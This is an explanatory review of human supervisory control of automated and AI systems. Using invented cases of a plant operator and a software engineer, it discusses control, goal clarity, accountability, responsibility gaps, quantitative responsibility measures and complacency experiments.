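# How AI tools change control, goals and responsibility for the people who supervise them

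## What supervisors of automated systems do, and what can change in their work

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to supervise the machine. Researchers have studied such supervision since the 1960s, mostly in aircraft, power stations and industrial plants, and more recently in software teams where AI systems write code. The change can affect how much control people have over their work, how clear their goals are and what they are held responsible for. Two invented cases illustrate these effects.

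A plant operator runs a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a chemical plant separates liquids by boiling them. For years she adjusted the valves herself and watched the temperatures respond. Then her company installed an AI optimiser. Every ten minutes it proposes temperatures and flows that should save energy, she approves or rejects them, and automatic controllers move the valves. ("Operator" in this field means anyone who runs or monitors a live system, such as a plant, a vehicle, an air-traffic sector or a security centre.)

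An engineer who maintains an insurance company's billing software used to write the code himself. Now he describes the change he wants to a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out software changes from a written description. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and returns the result for his approval. His name is recorded with every change he approves, as the operator's is in the shift log.

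### Supervisory control and its five functions

Both people now do supervisory control, which means they set goals for an automated system, watch it and intervene, instead of doing the task by hand. The term is based on an analogy with human staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed action and then summarize what happened for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does the subordinates' part.

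Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish two senses of "supervisory control". In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, under a blanket authorisation. The coding agent does this when it reads the test failures and rewrites its own code before the engineer sees anything. In the broader sense, the computer may only condense data and give advice, which is closer to what the optimiser does. The supervisor may not be able to tell the two apart, because she sees the process only through the computer.

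Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five functions.

| Function | What the supervisor does | The plant operator | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Works out what the system can do; sets goals, limits and a strategy | Decides how pure tonight's product must be and how hot the column may run | Decides what the billing change must achieve and which files must stay as they are |
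| Teach | Turns the plan into instructions | Enters the purity target and the temperature limit | Writes the task description |
| Monitor | Watches the work, judges whether it is on course, makes small adjustments | Compares each proposal with the trends on her screen | Follows the agent's log, reads the changed lines, checks the tests |
| Intervene | Revises the instructions or takes over | Rejects a proposal or switches the column to manual | Stops the agent, or repairs the code himself |
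| Learn | Uses the experience to plan better | Notes that proposals run too hot after a change of raw material | Notes which kinds of change come back with faults, and splits them up next time |

The supervisor's functions form loops that take different amounts of time. She moves between monitoring and small adjustments at short intervals, returns to the instructions at longer intervals after an intervention, and may not use what she learns in the next plan until weeks later. Most of the work is intermittent and involves more thinking than manual work.

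The list varies a little from text to text. Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct" for "teach". Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, adds a separate step, discovering that the system has failed or finished. This step matters because a supervisor who never discovers a failure won't know to intervene. *Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, lists the diagnosis of problems. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, start from the five but revise them for coding agents.

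Supervisors are also the backup. When the automation fails or meets a situation that its designers did not foresee, the human has to recover it, and Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the implied duty to make no errors is then especially great, just when the uncertainties are many. (The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had built a well-known argument on a similar tension a year earlier.)

### Perceived control, actual control and job control

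In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than a hundred terms psychologists use for control and sorted them partly by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or experiences of control. The distinction between objective and subjective control matters most for supervisory work.

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence how the work goes and how it turns out. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides it into contingency, the belief that the outcome is controllable, and competence, the belief that one has the skill to control it. The engineer might be sure that careful work prevents billing errors but doubt that he could prevent them himself, because he has not written any billing code for a year.

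Actual control is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an effective overseer needs, and three of their four conditions describe this ability well:

- causal power: an available action that makes a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: enough knowledge to see that a risk is near and which action would avert it;
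- self-control: the freedom and the attention to choose that action and carry it through.

Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition, fitting intentions, concerns motive, since a person who could avert a harm may not want to. A person may also only appear to have causal power. They call choices that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If the optimiser repeated the same proposal after every rejection, and the plant manager expected the shift to give in by the third round, the operator's reject button would be a pseudo-option too.

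Perceived and actual control can change independently. If the vendor added a dial labelled "caution" to the operator's screen that changed only the wording of the proposals, she might feel more in charge, but she would be no more able to stop a dangerous rise in pressure. The engineer could lose actual control while feeling as much in control as ever. If the agent's changes grew from forty lines to nine hundred over six months and he still had half an hour for each, he would be more likely to miss an error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems it omits, without adequate checking. It would weaken his actual control even if the changes stayed short.

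Surveys of workers usually measure job control, which means influence over decisions about one's own work and is wider than control over an automated system. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) explains that job control includes timing, methods and "decision latitude", which combines the authority to decide with room to use one's skills. The paper also points out that most models of job control describe whole jobs, whereas automation changes particular tasks. An operator who chooses her own breaks and the order of her rounds could report high job control even if she cannot stop the optimiser from overheating the column.

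Niehaus and colleagues describe a related distinction, made by the work psychologist Eberhard Ulich, between the choices a worker objectively has and the choices the worker perceives. A questionnaire can measure the objective choices only indirectly, through the worker's perception of them.

### Goal clarity and role clarity

Goal clarity means knowing what outcome counts as success and which goal comes first when goals compete. Role clarity means knowing one's responsibilities and what others expect. Survey scales for role clarity often include questions about goals, so a single score can combine the two.

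The operator may know that her role is to review a proposal every ten minutes, approve or reject it, and log the reason. But the optimiser saves energy by running the column closer to its temperature limit, and no one has told her whether the energy target or the safety margin has priority. The engineer could instead have clear priorities but an unclear role. He knows that correct bills matter more than speed, but not whether checking the agent's code for security holes is his job or the security team's.

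Goals must be stated more explicitly when a person supervises a process than when they control it by hand. At the valves, the operator could trade energy against purity by feel, but the optimiser needs a number for that trade-off. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a hierarchy in which goals pass down, resources and limitations come up from below, and the reasons for a decision lie at the next higher level. An operator who knows the temperature limit but not the reason for it has little basis for choosing between two conflicting targets. Sheridan and Hennessy also say that engineers often cannot quantify the criteria for good control, particularly in non-routine situations, which is partly why they leave those situations to a human.

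If the plant manager wrote in a memo that the safety margin always comes first, the operator's goal clarity would rise immediately. The memo would not change the tool or her means of intervening, and she might not feel any more influential.

A job can be clear but still not feasible. Role conflict occurs when a person faces demands that they cannot meet together, or lacks the resources to do their tasks. If the engineer's manager tells him to read every line the agent produces and also to approve thirty changes a day, he understands both instructions but cannot follow both.

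### Accountability, felt responsibility and legal liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) concerns European government but offers a general definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a professional association or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also face the possibility of consequences, even if none follow. Openness alone is not accountability on this definition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A log of the operator's approvals therefore makes her work visible, but it does not make her accountable if no one examines it.

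Accountability can rise while everything else stays the same. For example, the insurance company might start requiring whoever approves a change to explain any resulting billing failure to a review board. The engineer would then be much more accountable, even though he would have the same agent, the same half hour and the same goals.

Felt responsibility is a person's own judgement that an outcome was theirs to answer for, and it doesn't depend on an audience. The operator may feel responsible for a spoiled batch that nobody has asked her about. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, discuss how responsibility differs from accountability. They also distinguish the accountability that an audience assigns to a person from *felt accountability*, which is the person's own expectation that others may evaluate them and reward or punish them. The engineer may expect the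 review board to hold him accountable for a failure that he privately attributes to the agent.

Legal liability is a separate concept, meaning a duty in law to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Courts are only one of Bovens's forums, and they apply their own rules about who owes what to whom. After a billing failure, the insurer might have to compensate its customers, while the engineer might lose his job even though he owes them nothing in law.

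*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) states two usual conditions of moral responsibility: the person contributed causally to the outcome, and understood the situation well enough. When no one meets these conditions for a harm, there is a responsibility gap. Someone may still be blamed, and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator would be in that position if she approved a setting based on a faulty sensor reading she could not check, and the company then named operator error as the cause.

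### Why a new tool and a restructuring often arrive together

A restructuring is a change in an organisation's units, staffing or division of tasks. Automation makes one likely because one supervisor with a suitable computer can direct many automatic subsystems. Sheridan and Hennessy call this the fanning out of control, and they discuss staffing levels as part of system design. Where three columns once needed three operators at the valves, one operator may be able to approve the settings for all three, and the company has to decide what the other two operators will do. Once the engineer can start a second agent while the first is still running, his employer faces a similar decision.

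The optimiser also creates new work, because somebody has to set its objectives and maintain it. The company may give that job to a central group far from the plant. Sheridan groups centralised management control with loss of worker control in a list of ways automation can alienate workers.

Other changes at work make it harder to judge the effect of the tool itself. If an operator reports less control a year after starting to use an optimiser, the cause may be the optimiser, but it may also be the loss of two colleagues or a manager who now makes decisions from another city.

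### How researchers measure these things, and what the evidence can show

Researchers measure perceived control, job control, goal clarity and role clarity with questionnaires in which people rate statements about their own work. Measuring actual control requires a performance test, in which a researcher introduces a fault and records whether the person detects it, how long detection takes and whether a takeover succeeds. Felt responsibility is measured with ratings. In a study by Faas and colleagues, participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, the last of which ended in a crash whatever action they chose. They then rated their own responsibility, the AI system's and the developer's on seven-point scales. The researchers measured performance separately by recording how quickly participants chose and how often their choices in the first nine situations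 avoided a crash.

Researchers usually study accountability through records such as accident reports, disciplinary files and court judgments. These records show whom an institution blamed, but that person may not have had control.

Each kind of evidence has limits. Theory can explain why an effect should occur and help researchers decide where to look, but it cannot establish how often the effect occurs or how large it is. Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher varies one condition at a time, but their realism is limited. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a rare emergency is no longer rare once a simulator reproduces it, and that people may not take a game-like task seriously.

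Surveys reach many workers and record what they feel, but they do not test whether those workers could stop a failure. It is also hard to separate the effects of a tool from those of the restructuring around it using surveys. Field studies show the shortcuts, informal goals and management interference that laboratory studies leave out, but they usually cover few sites, and plants differ from one another.

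Accident investigations can reconstruct in detail who knew what and when. But because they start from failures, they provide little evidence about the times when a supervisor caught the problem, and they depend on memories that may be biased. They are also slow. Sheridan and Hennessy cite an analysis of decisions in nuclear plant failures that took nearly 120 hours per event and had only four major events to study.

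Researchers test remedies by comparing work with and without a change in training, design or rules. These tests can show that the change improved what the researchers measured during the trial. A trial that measured only operators' confidence could not show whether they had become better at catching bad settings.

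## Theories of why supervision weakens control and blurs responsibility

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automating a task may make the operator's job harder, although companies usually expect it to become easier. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Later theories address questions it treated briefly or not at all: which parts of a task to automate, how to design the job around the tool, and who must answer for a failure.

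### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The operator is also left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that the designer may have given little thought to supporting. Usually the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't working.

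Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. After taking over, the operator can't easily tell whether an odd response means that the process has a fault or that the last adjustment was misjudged. Operators also take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift does.

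Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The insurance company's engineer resembles those operators because he can judge billing code after years of writing it, while a colleague who joins after the coding agent is introduced may never write any.

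Supervisors also lack current knowledge of the process. A manual operator keeps her predictions and recent decisions in mind, and this knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to respond quickly to an alarm must decide with very little information.

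Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

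Bainbridge also described an "impossible task" that operators face when a computer is installed because it weighs more variables than a person can, faster and more accurately. No operator can check in real time whether such a computer is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear what she should base that on if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate.

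Not all of this applies to software. Bainbridge thought the hardest cases were processes that nobody can simply shut down, such as an aircraft in flight. The engineer can leave a doubtful change unreleased until he reads it in the morning, so he does not face the time pressure of a sudden takeover, but he can still lose the knowledge he needs to judge the code.

Bainbridge's paper argues from a modest number of studies, some of which complicate its argument. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less when environmental conditions were abnormal but more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore free attention for the hard parts of a task while eroding the skills those parts require.

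### Levels of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that the effects of automation depend on which part of a task it takes over and how fully. Their scheme, which Niehaus and colleagues summarise, divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Automation of each function can range from low to high.

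The plant's optimiser is highly automated in all four functions. It reads the sensors, forecasts the effect of each setting and chooses a setting, and automatic controllers move the valves. The operator can influence the process only between the decision and the action. The vendor could instead have built the optimiser to show her the forecasts for three settings and let her choose, which would have kept the analysis highly automated but not the decision.

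Under the scheme, designers choose a level of automation for each function, then estimate how much it would add to the person's mental workload, make them complacent, reduce their awareness of the situation and erode their skills. They adjust the level if these effects are too severe, and only then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The scheme even allows designers to automate decisions fully if nobody has to step in after a failure, or if the person who steps in has time to respond.

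David Kaber and Mica Endsley worked with ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Niehaus and colleagues report that the pair found the best performance at low to intermediate levels. Higher levels made it harder for people to recover from failures. In one of the favourable arrangements, the human and the machine shared monitoring, planning and the selection of options, and the human made the final decision.

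Leaving the final decision to a person gives her authority, but this does not help if she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. A level of automation describes who does what, so it has to be considered alongside what the person knows and how much time she has.

### How the design of the job changes the effect

Bainbridge called the supervisor's job "very boring but very responsible" when it offers no chance to keep the skills that the responsibility requires. She knew of an automated plant whose operators went back to running the process by hand at night unless managers stayed on site. The operators evidently wanted something from the work that automation had taken away.

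Control over one's work is central to the theory Robert Karasek published in 1979. In his demand-control model, strain depends on how much a job demands and on how much decision latitude the worker has. Niehaus and colleagues describe the four combinations:

| | Little decision latitude | Much decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Low demands** | Passive job | Quiet job |
| **High demands** | Stressful job | Active job |

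Karasek considered the active job the healthiest. He expected passive and stressful jobs to harm health and reduce people's abilities, a view similar to Bainbridge's on the loss of skill. An operator who supervises the optimiser might have a passive job for most of a night and a stressful one for the ten minutes after an alarm, and a questionnaire about her average workload would not show this change.

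Evidence for Karasek's model in automated work is mixed. In a survey of German employees, Niehaus and colleagues found that people who received more instructions from information and communication technology reported less job control. They did not report more burnout, although the model implies they would. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that other resources, such as support from managers, may have made up for the lost control.

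Role theory covers uncertainty about what the job is, which demands and latitude leave out. It treats a job as a set of expectations that others have of the person doing it, and predicts strain when those expectations clash or are vague. In 1970 John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman published questionnaire scales for these two problems, which they called role conflict and role ambiguity. Sawyer (1992) then divided role ambiguity into a lack of goal clarity and a lack of process clarity (knowing how to do the work).

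Automation could increase process clarity while reducing goal clarity. The optimiser gives the operator an exact procedure, so she may know better how to do her job. But if nobody has told her whether energy or safety comes first, she may know less about what the job is for. A scale that averaged the two kinds of clarity might show no change.

All of these effects could depend on managers' decisions about the job. Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, argue that the effects of technology on work are "not deterministic" and depend on the tool, the organisation's strategy, the workers' skills and managers' choices. Workers' reactions matter too, because people who mistrust a tool use it differently.

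Parker and Grote support this with a 1990 study of advanced manufacturing machines by Toby Wall and colleagues. The study compared giving operators the authority to deal with problems themselves with having them only monitor the machines while specialists handled problems. Performance and operators' well-being were better when operators dealt with the problems, especially on systems with many disturbances. Parker and Grote attribute the result to handling disturbances where they arise instead of referring them up the hierarchy.

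The finding also suggests a partial answer to Bainbridge, because operators who deal with the problems get regular practice. But if an optimiser fails only once a year, the right to fix it won't give operators enough practice to stay skilled. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Responsibility gaps and the moral crumple zone

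Moral responsibility usually requires causal contribution and understanding, and supervision can weaken both. If an operator has little chance of changing what the automation does, she contributes little to the outcome. She may also not understand the situation well if all her information comes from the same automation.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict its behaviour, because that behaviour changes with the data the machine receives. If such a machine does harm, it can create what he called a responsibility gap.

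Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the term covers at least four problems:

- a culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame for a harm;
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot explain their own part in it to those affected;
- a public accountability gap, when officials cannot explain a decision to the public;
- an active responsibility gap, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

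An organisation can close one of these gaps without closing the others. After a billing failure, for example, the insurance company might publish a full explanation and compensate its customers but find no one who deserved blame.

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish drew attention to the opposite danger, that a person receives blame she doesn't deserve. Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a moral crumple zone absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The nearest human operator is the most likely to be blamed because her name is in the log and her last action is easy to find. The same accident can involve both a culpability gap and a moral crumple zone, if nobody deserves the blame and the operator receives it anyway.

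### Meaningful human control and assigning duties in advance

One reply to Matthias is that an organisation can decide who is responsible before an accident happens. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) makes a version of this argument for AI-written software. In its invented example, a language model inserts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. The developer approves the change without reading it closely, the program fails, and a student cannot enrol.

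Camargo argues that the model produced the faulty expression and that the developer's approval did not make him its author. But identifying the author does not settle who should have caught the defect, who owed the student a working service or who must restore it, and these questions may have different answers. Camargo therefore wants teams to agree on their duties, including who can stop a release, who must question the evidence that the software works, and who investigates, repairs and explains a failure. He writes that to hold someone responsible, one must identify a relevant contribution, a duty that applied and evidence that connects the two.

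This reply works well for explanation, repair and compensation, because an organisation can assign those jobs whether or not anyone foresaw the harm, but it works less well for blame. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) separates role responsibility (the duties for which a person is accountable) from causal responsibility (the person's contribution to the outcome). A company can change role responsibility by reassigning duties, but causal responsibility also depends on the tool, the person's abilities and chance.

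Douer and Meyer give three reasons why a person's role responsibility and causal responsibility can differ. The company may withhold the authority that the role requires, which is known as a responsibility-authority double bind. The technology may be too opaque or too automated for the person to influence, even with full authority. Or the person may be free to override any decision, but her overrides may hardly change how often each outcome occurs.

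Advocates of "meaningful human control" want organisations to give people real influence as well as a formal role. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and other organisations promoted the idea for autonomous weapons. They argued that commanders and operators should have enough information to make conscious decisions and be able to intervene, and that designers should build weapons that make both possible.

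Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, apply meaningful human control to safety-critical operations in general. They prefer the term to "human oversight", which the European Union's AI regulation uses, because it also requires suitable systems and organisational structures. They define it through design, operations and learning from accidents. Design includes alarms that help people understand the situation, and operations includes training and the operators' physical and mental condition. They note that people may need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. A company that relied on an operator to stop a dangerous rise in pressure within two minutes would fail this standard even if her stop button worked.

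Interpretations of meaningful human control still differ, and some contradict one another. Douer and Meyer say that designers have no measure for comparing systems, and propose one.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility

The measure uses Shannon entropy, written H, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility as:

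Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action that the person and the automation carry out together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about the final action that would remain for someone who knew the automation's measurements, analysis and selected action. The model includes no other source of noise, so Douer and Meyer attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means that the automation's variables fully determine the action, and a score of 1 means that the action is independent of them.

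The formula becomes simpler when the automation only gives advice and the person always makes the final choice:

responsibility = H(action | advice) / H(action)

Suppose the optimiser recommends raising the column's temperature half of the time and lowering it the other half. The operator either follows the advice or does the opposite. She does the opposite equally often for both kinds of advice, so her actions also split evenly and H(action) is 1 bit. If she does the opposite 30% of the time, the uncertainty remaining once the advice is known is −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7, or about 0.52 + 0.36 = 0.88 bits. Dividing by H(action) gives a score of 0.88.

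| How often she departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| 30% of the time | 0.88 |
| 50% of the time | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

Overruling the optimiser one time in twenty already gives a score of 0.29, so the score is not the share of decisions in which she overrules it. The odd-looking bottom row follows from the definition, because if she always does the opposite, anyone who knows the advice also knows her action.

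A more serious weakness is that the score does not depend on whether she is right to depart from the advice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, spread evenly over both kinds of advice. One operator checks an independent pressure gauge and reverses 50 recommendations, all of them wrong. Another rolls a twenty-sided die for each recommendation and reverses it if the die shows a one. He also reverses 50 on average, but only about 5 of them are wrong. Both operators score 0.29, but the plant ends up with 950 correct settings under the first and about 860 under the second. An operator who approved everything would score 0 and leave the plant with 900 correct settings.

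Other measures can distinguish these two operators. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares people's decisions before and after they see the advice. Its measures include how often people keep a correct initial judgement when the advice is wrong, and how often they correct an initial error when the advice is right. The die-roller would do badly on the first, because he goes against wrong advice only about 5% of the time, but well on the second, because he follows nearly all correct advice. Both measures require a record of each person's judgement before the advice appears, which an ordinary shift log does not contain.

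Douer and Meyer's own example is an autonomous weapon that classifies targets. They assume a rational person who knows how accurate the automation is, so random departures do not arise. They calculate how responsibility changes with each side's detection sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell real targets from objects that resemble them. When the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's responsibility score falls below 20%. Above three times, it is close to 0. Ignoring timing, the score is the same whether the weapon waits for the human's approval or proceeds unless the human stops it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

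Differences in goals can raise the score again. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's score is below 10% if both value the possible outcomes similarly. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten, because the human then has reason to rely less on the advice. By the same logic, an operator who gives safety much more weight than the optimiser does would have more causal responsibility than one whose priorities match the optimiser's.

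The model also assumes that the statistics of the combined system stay the same over time, but Bainbridge's argument is about people whose skills fade and whose attention drifts. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times and checking whether it settles. A falling score would mean that the advice predicted an operator's actions better than before, most likely because she was departing from it less often. It would not show whether she had lost her skill or had learned, correctly, that the optimiser was usually right.

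#### A spoiled tank of milk

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the thirty sensors fails and reports that a full container is empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can check the container first, but this takes fifteen minutes and a climb up a ladder, and costs about 750 shekels if the container is empty.

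Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was full. Even when an operator thinks that a container still holds milk, the alert is therefore 99.8% likely to be right. In that case, flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. A rational operator always obeys the alert, so the model gives him a score of 0.

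Douer and colleagues then described an invented accident to people in five different jobs at the dairy. In the story, an operator follows a false alert on a busy morning and ruins about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the milk container half an hour earlier but was away on another task. The dairy's real control-room operator assigned the fictional operator little responsibility. The real shift supervisor held the fictional operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings to the supervisor's. The study apparently included only one person in each job, so it illustrates how far blame can differ from causal responsibility but cannot show how often it does.

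The score of 0 also depends on which actions the model includes. The calculation considers only flushing the container or climbing up to it, but the shift supervisor objected that the operator could have called him. A full container lasts four hours on average, so an alert half an hour after filling was far more suspect than a typical one, and a short call could have revealed the problem. The supervisor's criticism is therefore stronger than the score indicates, even though obeying the alert was sensible given what the operator knew.

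#### Judging a single event

An entropy score describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot be calculated for one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities a rational person would assign using all the available information with the probabilities based on the system alone and those based on the person's own observation alone. The closer the combined estimate is to the one based on the person's observation, the higher the score.

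The other new measure scores how reasonable the action was. It equals e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected value minus the best available action's expected value, so the best action scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system reports a signal. The warning alone would make a real signal about 72% likely, but the person's own observation puts the probability at only 1%, and the two together put it at about 8%. The person ignores the warning, and the signal turns out to be real. By this measure, the person supplied 79% of the information, yet the decision gets the maximum score of 1 for reasonableness. Someone can therefore contribute most of what led to a bad outcome and still have acted reasonably.

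The reasonableness score would usually expose the die-roller, because many of his reversals would go against strong evidence. But the score has its own weakness, because it depends on the units used to measure value. An action that is worse by one point scores 0.37. Dividing each point into ten makes the same action worse by ten points, and its score falls below 0.0001. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before comparing cases.

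### Where the theories make different predictions

Several of these theories make conflicting factual claims, which researchers can test. If Bainbridge is right, supervisors should handle the remaining failures worse as the automation becomes more reliable, because they get less practice. Parker and Grote's argument implies that the damage should vary between workplaces with the same tool. Operators who adjust and repair the optimiser themselves should cope better with a fault than operators who leave that work to a central group. A fair test would introduce the same fault in both kinds of workplace.

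The value of the final say is also disputed. On Douer and Meyer's account, the right to reject an optimiser's proposals adds little unless the operators have information or priorities that the optimiser lacks. Suppose two plants let their operators reject any proposal, but only one gives them an independent pressure gauge. If the right to reject preserves control by itself, both groups should stop dangerous settings about equally often. If Douer and Meyer are right, the group with the gauge should do much better.

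Karasek's model implies that more decision latitude improves well-being, especially in demanding jobs. Niehaus and colleagues contrast it with Peter Warr's "vitamin model", in which job control helps up to a point and then does harm. Warr did not specify where that point lies, which makes his prediction hard to refute. Role theory implies that a clear rule about whether energy or safety comes first should reduce strain, even if the operator gains no new powers. Nothing in Bainbridge's argument suggests that such a rule would make the operator better at taking over.

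As AI tools improve, the difference between how responsible supervisors feel and how much others blame them may grow. In experiments, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that people felt more responsible when they scored higher on the responsibility model, and Faas and colleagues found that felt responsibility changed with the number of actions people could choose from. Supervisors of very capable automation should therefore feel less responsible, but Elish's account gives no reason to expect others to blame them less.

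If Camargo is right about assigning duties in advance, the insurance company should get faster repairs and clearer explanations by naming a responsible reviewer for every change. But Elish's account suggests that this reviewer may also get the blame for the next failure. The company could check by recording how many faults its reviewers catch and whom it disciplines, before and after it introduces the rule.

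## Experiments on control, error detection and felt responsibility

Laboratory experiments have tested some of these predictions. Some experiments measure how well people catch failures, others record how much control or responsibility people say they feel, and a few compare those feelings with what the same people could actually do.

### Missing what the automation misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people worse at detecting failures. Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

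For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

The comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so it doesn't prove that good automation makes people careless. The constant groups included people whose automated routine missed many malfunctions throughout. A tool whose reliability stays constant may therefore dull attention even if that reliability is low.

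When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This complicates Bainbridge's point that people cannot watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. In these half-hour sessions, people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. An operator who watches one column might catch most of the optimiser's bad proposals, but start to miss them when the company gives her two more columns to run.

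Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem that the automation did not report. In a commission error, she follows wrong advice, sometimes even when other information contradicts it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both errors in their 2010 paper, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that both novices and experts become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't get rid of complacency. Automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and training and instructions don't prevent it. Based on this evidence, telling the operator to be careful or giving her a partner probably won't solve the plant's problem.

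### Taking over after watching

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, supported participants' decisions and then failed. Participants with lower situation awareness, a poorer grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure.

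How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the likely cause is a shift from active to passive processing. If so, the plant operator's habits matter as well as her formal powers. If she works out a setting herself before looking at the optimiser's proposal, she still processes the information actively. If she only reads and approves the proposal, she has the same authority but may be much slower when the proposals stop.

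In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of eighteen experiments. They ranked each form of automation by how much it took over, using the four functions of the levels scheme. More automation generally improved performance and lowered workload while it was working. It also tended to reduce people's situation awareness and to make performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

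This result supports Bainbridge's argument and gives designers a limit on how much to automate. The version of the optimiser that showed the operator forecasts for three settings and let her choose would stay on the safer side of that limit, but the version the company bought exceeds it.

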